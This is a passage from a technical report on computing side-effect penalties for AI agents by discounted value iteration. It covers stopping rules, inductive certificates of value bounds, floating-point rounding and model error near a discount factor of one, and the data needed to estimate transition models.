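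*From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (Grand-Clément, 2021) reviews methods that build each new estimate by adding and subtracting multiples of earlier estimates and their one-step updates. For some models with $N$ states, the error of any such method is at least a constant times $\gamma^t$ after $t$ rounds, for every $t$ up to $N-1$. In the worst case, then, none of these methods improves on the rate of plain value iteration during those rounds. With 1,000 states, this lower bound covers all 459 rounds of the reachability count at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only the first 999 of the 4,603 at 0.999. It does not apply to methods that solve equations for many states at once.

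Finding an exactly optimal policy can take even more iterations than the counts above. Feinberg and Huang (2013) show in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* that the number of iterations needed can grow arbitrarily fast with the size of the model. When two actions have almost the same value, the estimates must be precise enough to tell them apart.

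Most of the penalties avoid this problem because they use only optimal values, which are the same for tied policies. The exception is the future-task reward with a reference agent in stochastic environments. Its value depends on when the reference agent arrives, and two policies with the same expected $\gamma^N$ can have different spreads of arrival times. A designer who wants to verify this version should therefore specify the reference agent's policy, so that the proof doesn't have to identify an optimal one.

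## Stopping rules and certificates

The guaranteed round counts cover the worst case, and many models need fewer. To stop early, a program has to work out from its current estimates how far they are from the true values. The usual signal is the residual, the largest change that one more application of the Bellman operator would make to any state's value. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2026) describes the customary rule, which ends value iteration once two successive estimates differ by less than a small fixed number. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, this rule can stop while some estimates are almost entirely wrong.

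### How much error a small change allows

Let $v$ be an estimate with residual $\delta$, and let $e$ be its largest error in any state. Since $TV^* = V^*$, we can compare $v$ with $V^*$ by way of $Tv$:

$$e \;\le\; \max_x |v(x)-(Tv)(x)| + \max_x |(Tv)(x)-(TV^*)(x)| \;\le\; \delta + \gamma e.$$

Solving for $e$ gives

$$e \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The newer estimate $Tv$ has an error of at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, by the contraction property. With a residual of $\delta = 0.001$, $v$ can be off by up to 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.1 at 0.99 and 1 at 0.999. Reachabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the bound at 0.999 is uninformative.

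Errors of that size do occur, for example in the four-state box world at $\gamma = 0.999$. A program that starts every reachability at 1 and stops when no value changes by more than 0.001 will stop after the first round, which lowers the estimate for every state other than the target from 1 to 0.999. Its estimates for getting the box from the middle to the left or right are correct. But it puts the reachability of "left", "middle" and "right" from the corner at 0.999, when the true value is 0, so it computes a penalty of 0.00025 for the corner push instead of 0.75.

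Starting from 0 is no safer. Suppose each step gives the agent a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching some state. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to just under 0.001, and the program stops, even though the true reachability at $\gamma = 0.99999$ is 0.99.

The remedy is a threshold that shrinks with $1-\gamma$. To get $Tv$ to within $\varepsilon$, the program must continue until the change is at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.00001 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.999$. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) uses the same bound for two-player games in which the discount factor varies from state to state, replacing $\gamma$ with an upper limit on the discount factors. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022) prove a rule with half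 this threshold, because they want the policy to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best and the error in the values enters that comparison twice.

If an auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1 and value iteration starts from 0, the change in round $n$ is at most $\gamma^{n-1}$. The corrected rule therefore stops no later than the guaranteed number of rounds. It stops earlier only if the changes shrink faster than this bound, which doesn't happen in any model with a state that yields a reward of 1 at every step forever.

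At $\gamma = 1$ the bound divides by zero, which fits the earlier failures of plain value iteration. *Sound Value Iteration* reports another case, in which a threshold of one in a million left an error of 0.025. Granzotto and colleagues derive error bounds that stay finite at $\gamma = 1$, but only for deterministic systems whose costs meet conditions from control theory, which a general world model might not meet.

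### Using the smallest and the largest change

The residual bound treats every state as if it could be off by the largest change in either direction. Often all states are still changing by nearly the same amount, and then the remaining error is easy to predict. Let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest values of $(Tv)(x)-v(x)$ over all states, counting decreases as negative. Then

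$$v + d_{\min} \le Tv \le v + d_{\max}.$$

For auxiliary values, adding a constant $c$ to every estimate adds $\gamma c$ to the result of a round. Applying $T$ to the left-hand inequality gives $Tv + \gamma d_{\min} \le T^2v$. Applying it again gives $T^2v + \gamma^2 d_{\min} \le T^3v$, and so on. Chaining these inequalities together adds up $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ copies of $d_{\min}$. The right-hand side works the same way, so

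$$Tv + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d_{\min} \;\le\; V^* \;\le\; Tv + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d_{\max}.$$

The width of the MacQueen–Porteus bounds is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the span $d_{\max}-d_{\min}$, the difference between the largest and smallest changes in the states' values. If every state's value changes by the same amount, the bounds meet, however large that amount is.

The span stopping rule, which Feinberg and He analyze, ends value iteration when the span is at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. The bounds are then at most $\varepsilon$ apart. The value of the policy that picks the maximizing actions in the last round lies between the same two bounds, so it is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

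The saving can be enormous. Remove the corner from the box world, so that the agent can move the box freely between left, middle and right, and give a reward of 1 for each step the box spends on the left. Starting from 0, value iteration produces these estimates:

| Round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $1+\gamma$ | $\gamma$ | 0 |
| 3 | $1+\gamma+\gamma^2$ | $\gamma+\gamma^2$ | $\gamma^2$ |

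In the third round every value rises by $\gamma^2$, so the span is 0 and the bounds give the exact answer for any $\gamma$. By comparison, the guaranteed count for a width of 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$ was 917 rounds.

With the corner back in the model, a box in the corner earns nothing, so its value never changes and $d_{\min}$ stays at 0. The value of "left" still rises by $\gamma^{n-1}$ in round $n$, so the span is $\gamma^{n-1}$ and the rule needs all 917 rounds. This is unfortunate for side-effect penalties, because the corner is the reason for having a penalty. An irreversible action can split a model into parts with different long-run rewards, and the span then shrinks no faster than the residual. Feinberg and He give a similar example, in which the agent chooses once between a reward of 1 forever and a reward of −1 forever.

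The span must shrink faster when every two state-action pairs can lead to some of the same next states. If every two pairs share at least a tenth of their next-state probability, each round multiplies the span by at most $0.9\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.999$, with rewards between 0 and 1, reaching a width of 0.01 then takes at most 110 rounds instead of 11,508. In a deterministic world, however, two actions with different results share no probability, so the guaranteed factor goes back to $\gamma$. Finding the overlap also requires comparing every pair with every other, which can take more computation than solving the model.

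### Why reachability gains less

In a reachability problem the target's value is always 1, so its change is always 0, and $d_{\min} \le 0 \le d_{\max}$ from the first round. If the program starts from 0, its estimates only rise, so $d_{\min}$ is 0 and the lower bound is $Tv$. The width is then $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change, the same as under the residual rule. Leaving the target out of the minimum would not be valid, because the derivation lets every state's value keep changing, but an agent that reaches the target has nothing more to gain.

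The ratio bounds in *Sound Value Iteration* avoid this by considering only states where the outcome is still open. They carry over to discounting when the policy is fixed. Let $x_s$ be the discounted value of arriving from $s$ within $k$ steps, and let $y_s$ be $\gamma^k$ times the probability of still being under way after $k$ steps. By the same argument as before, the value of every open state lies between the smallest and largest ratios $x_s/(1-y_s)$ over the open states. The denominator is positive because $y_s \le \gamma^k < 1$ for $k \ge 1$.

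For example, suppose the agent reaches the target with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise stays put, with $\gamma = 0.999$. After one round, the bound based on the largest change says only that the reachability is between 0.001 and 0.999. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.001}{1-0.999\times 0.999} \approx 0.49975,$$

which is the exact answer. With several open states the ratios usually differ, and any trap left among them has ratio 0 and holds the lower bound down. With a choice of actions the method also needs the extra care that it needs without discounting.

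### Inductive certificates

All these rules rely on the program that ran them. If the program has a bug, the residual it computes may also be wrong, so an independent checker needs a certificate.

For discounted values, the certificate can consist of the bounds themselves. Suppose two functions $L$ and $U$ satisfy

$$L \le TL \qquad\text{and}\qquad TU \le U$$

in every state. Then $L \le V^* \le U$. To prove the lower bound, apply $T$ to both sides of $L \le TL$. Since $T$ preserves order, this gives $TL \le T^2L$, and repeating the step gives

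$$L \le TL \le T^2L \le T^3L \le \cdots$$

For $\gamma < 1$ this sequence converges to $V^*$ from any starting point, so $L$ can't exceed $V^*$. The upper bound follows in the same way with the inequalities reversed. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz have proved both directions in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

The name "inductive" refers to this repetition, in which verifying one step covers infinitely many. In each state, the lower bound requires only one action that achieves $L$, while the upper bound requires every action to stay within $U$.

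Any approximate solution can be turned into a certificate, whether it comes from value iteration, from a neural network or from an agent's trial and error. If $v$ has residual $\delta$, let $c = \delta/(1-\gamma)$ and shift $v$ down and up by $c$:

$$L = v - c, \qquad U = v + c.$$

One round applied to $L$ gives $TL = Tv - \gamma c \ge v - \delta - \gamma c$. Since $\delta + \gamma c = c$, the right-hand side is $L$, so $TL \ge L$. The same calculation with the signs and inequality reversed gives $TU \le U$. For reachability, the target keeps its value of 1, and the designer can cut off the other bounds at 0 and 1 without invalidating them.

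### A three-state check

Suppose a robot in a corridor has to get outside. One step takes it to a door. Each attempt to open the door takes one step and has a 50% chance of putting the robot outside. The robot can also wait in either place. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a rough calculation gives estimated values of 0.74 for the corridor and 0.82 for the door.

One round changes the first value to $0.9 \times 0.82 = 0.738$ and the second to $0.9\,(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.82) = 0.819$. The residual is 0.002, so the shift is $0.002/0.1 = 0.02$.

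| State | $v$ | $L$ | $TL$ | $U$ | $TU$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.756 |
| door | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.828 |
| outside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, $L \le TL$ and $TU \le U$, so the bounds hold. Waiting gives lower values than moving on, so it doesn't affect the maxima. The true values are about 0.736 and 0.818.

No value rose in the test round, so $Tv \le v$, and the original estimate $v$ meets the condition for $U$. Using it as the upper bound halves the width from 0.04 to 0.02. This again follows the MacQueen–Porteus idea of shifting the upper bound by the largest change, here 0, and the lower bound by the smallest.

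At $\gamma = 0.999$, a residual of 0.002 would require a shift of 2. The certificate would still be valid, but after clipping to $[0, 1]$ it would give no information about the values.

### Finding, storing and checking

Checking a certificate takes one application of the Bellman operator per bound, whatever the discount factor. In the 1,000-state gridworld with five actions, one application took about 5,000 multiplications. Checking both bounds for all 1,000 targets therefore takes about 10 million multiplications, whereas computing them by interval iteration took 4.6 billion at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 46 billion at 0.999.

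The discount factor matters for finding a narrow certificate. With the symmetric shift, a width of $w$ requires an estimate with a residual of at most $w(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.000005 for $w = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.999$. Interval iteration produces a certificate in every round, because its starting bounds of 0 and 1 satisfy the two conditions and applying $T$ preserves those conditions. It still needs the usual number of rounds to produce a narrow certificate.

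That cost depends on the method, and sometimes a guess does better. Consider the upper bound on getting the box from the corner back to the middle. The bound $U = 0$ in the corner passes the test immediately, since $\gamma \times 0 \le 0$. Even if someone frees the box with probability one in a million per step, a guess of 0.0001 works at $\gamma = 0.99$:

$$0.99\,(0.000001 \times 1 + 0.999999 \times 0.0001) \approx 0.00009999 \le 0.0001.$$

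Value iteration needed 459 rounds to bring the width for this target down to 0.01.

Certificates for the reachabilities also certify the penalty, with some extra arithmetic. In the original four-state world, the exact reachabilities of "left", "middle" and "right" serve as both $L$ and $U$. These 12 numbers are enough to prove that the corner push has a penalty of exactly $(1+2\gamma)/4$, because the box is already in the fourth target, "corner", which therefore adds no loss. In general, a proof that a penalty is large can leave out any target, since no term of the average is negative, but a proof that it is small has to cover every target.

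Storage can become the tightest limit. With 1,000 states, two bounds for every pair of states take up 16 megabytes at eight bytes per number. With a million states they take up 16 terabytes, although a computer doing ten billion multiplications per second could check the bounds in about 17 minutes if it could read them fast enough. The checker can save space by handling one target at a time and keeping only the running total of the penalty, but then a second checker has to compute the certificates again.

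*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) contrasts fixed-point certificates, which bound the value in every state, with Farkas certificates, which prove only that the initial state meets one given threshold. Fixed-point certificates are more convenient for a penalty, because the current state and the baseline state both change as the agent moves.

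### What goes wrong without discounting

At $\gamma = 1$, the upper condition $TU \le U$ still proves that $U$ is an upper bound on the reachability probability. Applying $T$ repeatedly, starting from 0 outside the target, gives estimates that increase to the true probability and, under this condition, never exceed $U$.

With $\gamma = 1$, the lower condition no longer proves anything by itself. For a box stuck in the corner and the target "middle", the claim $L = 1$ passes the test even though the true probability is 0, because doing nothing for one step leaves the box in the corner and $1 \le 1$. The proof above fails because applying $T$ repeatedly leaves the false value unchanged. With any $\gamma$ below 1, the claim fails the test, since it would require $1 \le \gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.999999$ it fails by only one part in a million, so the checker needs arithmetic precise enough to detect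 that difference.

Chatterjee and colleagues repair the undiscounted lower bound with a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity, with 0 at the target. It has to meet these conditions:

- In each state with a finite rank, other than the target, some action keeps up the claimed value, meaning that the average of $L$ over its successors is at least $L$ in the current state. The same action also has some chance of leading to a state with a lower rank.
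- Every state with $L > 0$ has a finite rank.

An agent that follows these actions always has some chance of reaching the target within as many steps as its current rank. So in a finite model, with probability 1, it ends up either at the target or in a state of infinite rank, where $L$ is 0. Since $L$ doesn't fall on average along the way, the probability of ending at the target is at least the value of $L$ at the start.

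The two rooms from the earlier example, where only $q$ has the risky exit, show how the ranks work. Claiming $L = 1$ in both rooms passes the basic test, since walking preserves the value. But under this claim the exit is worth only $1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3$, so it doesn't preserve the value. With only walking left, each room would need a higher rank than the other. No finite ranks satisfy this, so the checker rejects the claim. With the correct value of $1/2$, the exit is worth $1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2$, which preserves the value, so $q$ gets rank 1 and $p$ gets rank 2.

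For minimal probabilities, the ranks must bound the distance to the target even when the agent tries to avoid it. Expected rewards need their own certificates, some of which use a different kind of rank. Discounted values need none of this, so discounting simplifies the certificate as well as making the operator a contraction.

### Measured costs of certification

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound, and generated a verified checker from the proof. They also extended Storm to produce the certificates, either as exact fractions using policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, or with interval iteration in faster floating-point arithmetic. Rounding in the floating-point version often broke the inequalities, so they adjusted the method to leave some slack in them.

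The paper tests both methods on a standard collection of verification problems and some models with complicated loops, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. Between them, exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration certified 396 of 447 cases, although the two sets the paper describes, of 366 and 71 cases, add up to only 437. Producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as plain policy iteration, and between 1.5 and 4 times as long as plain interval iteration. Running the verified checker afterwards roughly doubled the total time for policy iteration and pushed some more cases over the time or memory limit.

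For models with up to 100,000 states, Storm usually produced a certificate within a minute, and the checker took a few seconds. With a million states, the checker usually finished within 30 seconds, and much of that time went to reading the files. Above ten million states, Storm usually ran out of time before it produced a certificate. Checking also exposed bugs in the new Storm code while the researchers were writing it. They haven't verified the step that builds the model from its description or the code that reads the files, so an error in either could still result in a correct proof about the wrong model.

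These experiments concern undiscounted problems, but a designer can use the same tools for a discounted penalty. The designer adds a "stopped" state to the model and makes every action lead there with probability $1-\gamma$, as in the breakdown reading. The ordinary probability of reaching the target then equals the discounted reachability, and the checker can verify it without any changes. The measured overheads may not carry over, because none of the tests was designed to vary a discount factor.

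*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) develops certificates for games in which an opponent makes some of the moves. A checker can confirm these certificates by testing a list of inequalities.

The alternative is to verify the solver itself. The verified interval iteration by Kohlen and colleagues handled 49 test cases with between one million and 100 million states. It matched the speed of unverified programs, and no case reached the ten-minute limit. They note that a separate checker would probably be simpler to verify and would leave programmers free to improve the solver. But the checker would have to read the whole model, and it would need evidence that an earlier step had removed the loops, because otherwise the certified solution might not be the true probability. With $\gamma < 1$ the equation has only one solution, so the checker would not need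 that evidence.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified solvers for discounted models directly, and corrected a mistake in a textbook proof while doing so. They tested the solvers on problems from a 2018 planning competition, with $\gamma = 0.95$, an accuracy of 0.05 and a limit of four hours. The fully verified version of value iteration used exact fractions, which grow longer with every round, and it solved 24 of 47 cases. When a fast unverified program did the iterations and the verified program did only the final pass, they solved 40 together. The final pass is essentially a certificate check. This combined design is more promising for $\gamma$ near 1, where exact value iteration would need many more rounds.

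Some models have too many states to list one by one. For these, *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) verifies a method that describes each state by several variables and approximates the value function by a weighted sum of simple functions. An outside program solves the optimization problems, and a verified checker confirms its answers. In a test with a ring of 19 computers, each either working or broken, the method handled about half a million states in 92 seconds at $\gamma = 0.9$. For larger rings, the outside program could not find an exact solution.

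When the weights settle, the verified error bound is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the residual. The multiplier is 18 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,998 at 0.999. In ordinary value iteration, more rounds make the residual as small as needed. Here the weighted sum may be unable to represent the true values, in which case the residual stops shrinking and more computing time alone won't help. The designer would then have to choose better functions for the sum to certify a narrow bound at a high discount factor.

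## Rounding and model error near a discount factor of one

More iterations narrow the bounds, but they can't remove the uncertainty caused by rounding in stored numbers or by any small errors in a world model's transition probabilities. This uncertainty grows as the discount factor approaches 1.

### How rounding errors add up

Suppose rounding puts every value off by at most $\eta$ in each round of value iteration. The next round multiplies the existing error by at most $\gamma$ and adds up to $\eta$. If the initial error is $e_0$, the error after $n$ rounds is therefore at most

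$$\gamma^n e_0 + \eta\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}) \;\le\; \gamma^n e_0 + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. The same sum appears in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), where the repeated error comes from approximating the value function. *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (2025) analyzes value iteration with a small error of any kind in each round, such as the error from estimating an average.

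The error can get this large. If a state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the program loses $\eta$ in each round, the computed value settles at $(1-\eta)/(1-\gamma)$, which is $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ too low.

Most programs use double precision, a 64-bit format with about 16 significant digits. Its rounding error is proportional to the size of the number and is about $10^{-16}$ for numbers near 1. Reachabilities never exceed 1, so rounding can cause an error of roughly $10^{-16}/(1-\gamma)$ in them. Auxiliary values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which increases $\eta$ by that factor, so their error can reach roughly $10^{-16}/(1-\gamma)^2$.

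| $\gamma$ | Reachability | Auxiliary value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | $10^{-13}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| $1-10^{-6}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| $1-10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 1 |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, since a state with many possible successors needs more additions and so more rounding. At 0.999, double precision is accurate enough for any of the penalties. Single precision, which has about seven digits, isn't, because the errors can reach about 0.0001 for reachability and 0.1 for auxiliary values.

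Attainable utility preservation is affected most because it subtracts one large auxiliary value from another. At $\gamma = 1-10^{-6}$, two values near a million can each be off by 0.0001, so about ten of their digits are correct. If an action loses the agent one step's reward, the values differ by 1. Subtracting them removes the leading digits they share but keeps both errors, which leaves about four correct digits. If the loss is only 0.0001, the combined errors can exceed it. Multiplying all values by $1-\gamma$ beforehand doesn't help, because it shrinks the difference and the errors by the same factor.

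Even storing $\gamma$ in double precision can introduce an error of about $5\times10^{-17}$ when $\gamma$ is just below 1. At $\gamma = 1-10^{-6}$, this changes $1/(1-\gamma)$ by up to about 0.00006. A designer can avoid the error by choosing a value that the format stores exactly, such as $1-2^{-20}$.

### Directed rounding and exact fractions

Ordinary rounding goes to the nearest available number, so it can push a lower bound above the true value or an upper bound below it. Hartmanns demonstrated the problem with a small model in which the true probability of reaching the target is $1/2 + 10^{-18}$, which double precision stores as exactly $1/2$. When checking whether this probability is at most $1/2$, the verification program Storm wrongly answered yes, even with its sound algorithm. Interval iteration in a second program, mcsta, gave the same wrong answer. In a third, PRISM, the answer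 depended on the requested precision.

Directed rounding fixes this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With this change, mcsta returned "unknown" for the same question, which is correct when the bounds lie on both sides of the threshold.

The bounds then stay sound, but they may never meet. If an upper bound is $g$ above the true value, a round of exact arithmetic may lower it by only $(1-\gamma)g$. Once that decrease is smaller than the spacing between neighboring double-precision numbers, rounding up cancels it and the bound stops moving. For values near 1, the bound can stop about $10^{-16}/(1-\gamma)$ above the true value. The program therefore also has to stop when no bound changes, and report the width it has reached.

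Rounding doesn't stall upper bounds on lost options in this way, because the spacing between stored numbers shrinks as the bounds fall towards 0.

Hartmanns measured the extra running time from directed rounding on 31 test cases. On a recent Intel laptop, changing the rounding direction for every update roughly doubled the running time when using the processor's own instructions, and using the standard library function was far slower. Updating all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds requires only two changes per round, which added negligible time. Newer processors with the AVX-512 instruction set allow the direction to be set in each operation, and on these directed rounding added almost no time.

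Kohlen and colleagues used these instructions in their verified program. Their proof guarantees that the bounds are sound, but not that they meet in floating-point arithmetic. Still, the bounds came within the requested $10^{-6}$ of each other in all their test cases.

Exact fractions avoid rounding, but at $\gamma = 999/1000$ each multiplication by $\gamma$ can add three digits to the denominator. After the 4,603 rounds needed for a width of 0.01, the upper bound on a lost option has a denominator of more than 13,800 digits. Hartmanns and Kaminski explain that Storm therefore uses policy iteration and exact equation solving when a user asks for exact results, and that the computation exact arithmetic requires limits this approach to relatively small models.

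To limit this growth, a designer can compute the bounds with directed rounding, then use exact fractions only for the single round that checks them as an inductive certificate. Chatterjee and colleagues found that directed rounding produced significantly more valid certificates than ordinary rounding.

### When the transition probabilities are wrong

Let $p$ be the real transition probabilities and $\hat p$ those in the model. Suppose that for every state and action, the total absolute difference $\sum_z |\hat p(z)-p(z)|$ is at most $\delta$. For example, if the model's probability is 0.005 too low for one next state and 0.005 too high for another, the total difference is 0.01.

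Suppose the true values lie in an interval of length $S$. Since $\hat p$ and $p$ both add up to 1, subtracting the interval's midpoint from every value doesn't change the difference between the two averages. The remaining numbers are at most $S/2$ in size, so

$$\Big|\sum_z \big(\hat p(z)-p(z)\big)\,V^*(z)\Big| \;\le\; \frac{\delta S}{2}.$$

Each round in the wrong model thus adds an error of at most $\gamma\delta S/2$. As with rounding, the errors add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times this amount. $S$ is at most 1 for reachability and $1/(1-\gamma)$ for an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, which gives

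$$\text{reachability: } \frac{\gamma\delta}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \text{auxiliary value: } \frac{\gamma\delta}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Reinforcement learning researchers know the second bound as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it greatly overstates the error when $\delta$ is larger than $1-\gamma$. The usual proof misplaces the same amount of probability again at every step, and after enough steps this adds up to more than all the probability there is. By tracking how much the two distributions still overlap, they get a bound that no one can improve:

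$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta/2)}.$$

They prove the bound for a fixed policy. It also holds for optimal values, because if no policy's value changes by more than this amount, the maximum doesn't either.

Discounted reachability is $1-\gamma$ times the value of a reward of 1 for every step at the target, if the agent stays there after arriving. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ therefore gives a bound for reachability:

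$$\frac{\gamma\delta/2}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta/2}.$$

The error is exactly this large in one case of the four-state box world. Suppose a box in the corner really stays there forever, but the model includes a 0.005 chance per step that someone moves it back to the middle. Then $\delta = 0.01$. The true reachability of "middle" from the corner is 0, so the error equals the model's value.

| $\gamma$ | Simple bound on the error | Actual error | True penalty for the corner push | Penalty in the wrong model |
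|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.33 | 0.745 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 5.0 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

At $\gamma = 0.999$, the wrong model hides five sixths of the penalty.

A checker would still accept a certificate that the penalty is 0.125, because that is correct for the model it was given, even though the model is wrong. To draw a conclusion about the world, the designer needs separate evidence for an upper limit on $\delta$, and then has to widen the bounds by the resulting error. Keeping the error in each reachability below 0.01 requires $\delta$ to be below about 0.0002 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.00002 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

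### How much data an estimated model needs

If designers don't know the transition probabilities, they can estimate them by trying each action in each state $n$ times and counting where it leads. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the optimal value of taking any action in any state is correct to within $\varepsilon$ if

$$n \ge \frac{1369\,\ln(16M/\alpha)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2},$$

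where $M$ is the number of state-action pairs and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The same number of observations is enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. For that task they also prove a matching lower bound, so no method that fixes its sample sizes in advance can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier guarantees applied only above a minimum amount of data. The result by Zurek and Chen covers every useful accuracy and removes the extra logarithmic factors in their 2025 analysis.

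For auxiliary values in units of reward, going from $\gamma = 0.99$ to 0.999 therefore takes 1,000 times as much data. Reachability is much cheaper. An error of $\varepsilon$ in reachability corresponds to an error of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the value of a reward at the target, and putting this into the formula cancels two of the three powers:

$$n \ge \frac{1369\,\ln(16M/\alpha)}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

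The same step in $\gamma$ then takes only ten times as much data. However, detecting a one-step delay, whose penalty is about $1-\gamma$, requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink with $1-\gamma$, so the data needed again grows with the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Zurek and Chen also show that one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the original formula can be replaced by the span, the difference between the highest and lowest optimal values. If the agent can always get from any state to any other within $k$ steps, the span is at most $k$. An irreversible action can make the span as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, and then the replacement doesn't improve the formula.

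The constant 1,369 is large enough that a cruder argument often gives a smaller number. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent samples strays from its mean, bounds the error that the estimated probabilities add in one round. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ then bounds the total. This requires about

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2KM/\alpha)}{2(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$$

observations of each pair for $K$ targets. With 1,000 states, five actions, every state as a target, an error of 0.01 and 99% confidence, the two formulas give:

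| $\gamma$ | From Zurek and Chen | From Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 31 billion | 1 billion |
| 0.999 | 310 billion | 100 billion |
| 0.9999 | 3.1 trillion | 10 trillion |

Hardly anyone could collect that much data outside a simulator, but these are worst-case numbers, and a particular penalty may need far less. Suppose a box in the corner has stayed there in all $n$ observed steps. With 95% confidence, its chance of getting out is at most about $3/n$ per step, so the reachability of any position outside the corner is at most about $3/(n(1-\gamma))$. Getting this bound below 0.01 takes about 30,000 observations at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 300,000 at 0.999.

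All these results assume that designers can observe the outcome of any action in any state as often as they like. To learn what happens after an irreversible action, someone has to take it many times. That is harmless in a simulator, but the results then depend on how accurate the simulator is.

### Planning with a smaller discount factor

When data are scarce, agents sometimes do better if they plan with a smaller discount factor than the one designers use to evaluate them. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2015, as *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recounts. They proved that a lower discount factor restricts planning to a less complex set of policies, so the agent is less likely to fit its plan to chance patterns in the data. The benefit was larger when the model came from less data. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer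 in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that in problems with a separate value for each state, lowering the discount factor worked about as well as L2 regularization, a common technique that penalizes large estimates.

In *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) study an agent with an imperfect model of events outside its control, such as patients arriving at a hospital. They split the agent's loss into two parts. The first comes from shortsighted planning and increases as $\gamma$ is lowered. The second comes from the model's errors, and its bound contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 999 at $\gamma = 0.999$ and 9 at 0.9. The best discount factor for planning therefore depends on how good the model is. This also fits the decline that Turner and colleagues observed in attainable utility preservation as $\gamma$ approached 1.

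These findings concern the choice of a policy, whereas a penalty depends on the values themselves. In the box example, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.999 to 0.9 reduces the error in the penalty from 0.62 to 0.03. But the designer then has a more accurate estimate of a different penalty, one that ignores most distant losses.

A lower discount factor also acts like a prior belief that has more influence on state-action pairs with more data, as Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*. As a result, it performs poorly when data is spread unevenly across those pairs.

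Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.999 to 0.99 has the same effect as keeping 0.999 and adding a 0.9% chance that the process stops at each transition. A prior worth $m$ imaginary observations has weight $m/(n+m)$ next to $n$ real ones. For this weight to be 0.9% everywhere, the prior must be worth about one observation where there are 100 real ones, and about 9,000 where there are a million. Normally a prior should matter less as data accumulate.

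The data for side-effect models is likely to be uneven, because people avoid irreversible actions and rarely see what follows them. Rathnam and colleagues recommend setting the amount of regularization separately for each state-action pair. For a penalty with sound bounds, the designer could similarly keep the discount factor unchanged and allow a larger $\delta$ only for pairs with little data. The bounds would then widen only for options that depend on those pairs.

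## When the cost is lower than the worst case, and which algorithms avoid it

Value iteration needs 459 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 4,603 at 0.999 to guarantee a width of 0.01. These counts hold for every model, including those far easier than the worst case. Some of the computation is also specific to value iteration, and other algorithms avoid it.

### Deterministic worlds

Suppose every move succeeds, and let $d(x)$ be the number of steps from state $x$ to the target. The upper estimate starts at 1 everywhere. In each round, a state's new estimate is $\gamma$ times the largest estimate among its successors, so after $n$ rounds it is

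$$U_n(x) = \gamma^{\min(d(x),\,n)}.$$

The lower estimate starts at 0. After $n$ rounds it is $\gamma^{d(x)}$ if $d(x) \le n$, and 0 otherwise. Both estimates are therefore exact from round $d(x)$ on, whatever the discount factor. If the agent can't reach the target, $d(x)$ is infinite and the upper estimate is $\gamma^n$ after $n$ rounds. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the estimates for a state 50 steps from the target are exact after 50 rounds, while a state from which the agent can't reach the target needs all 4,603 rounds.

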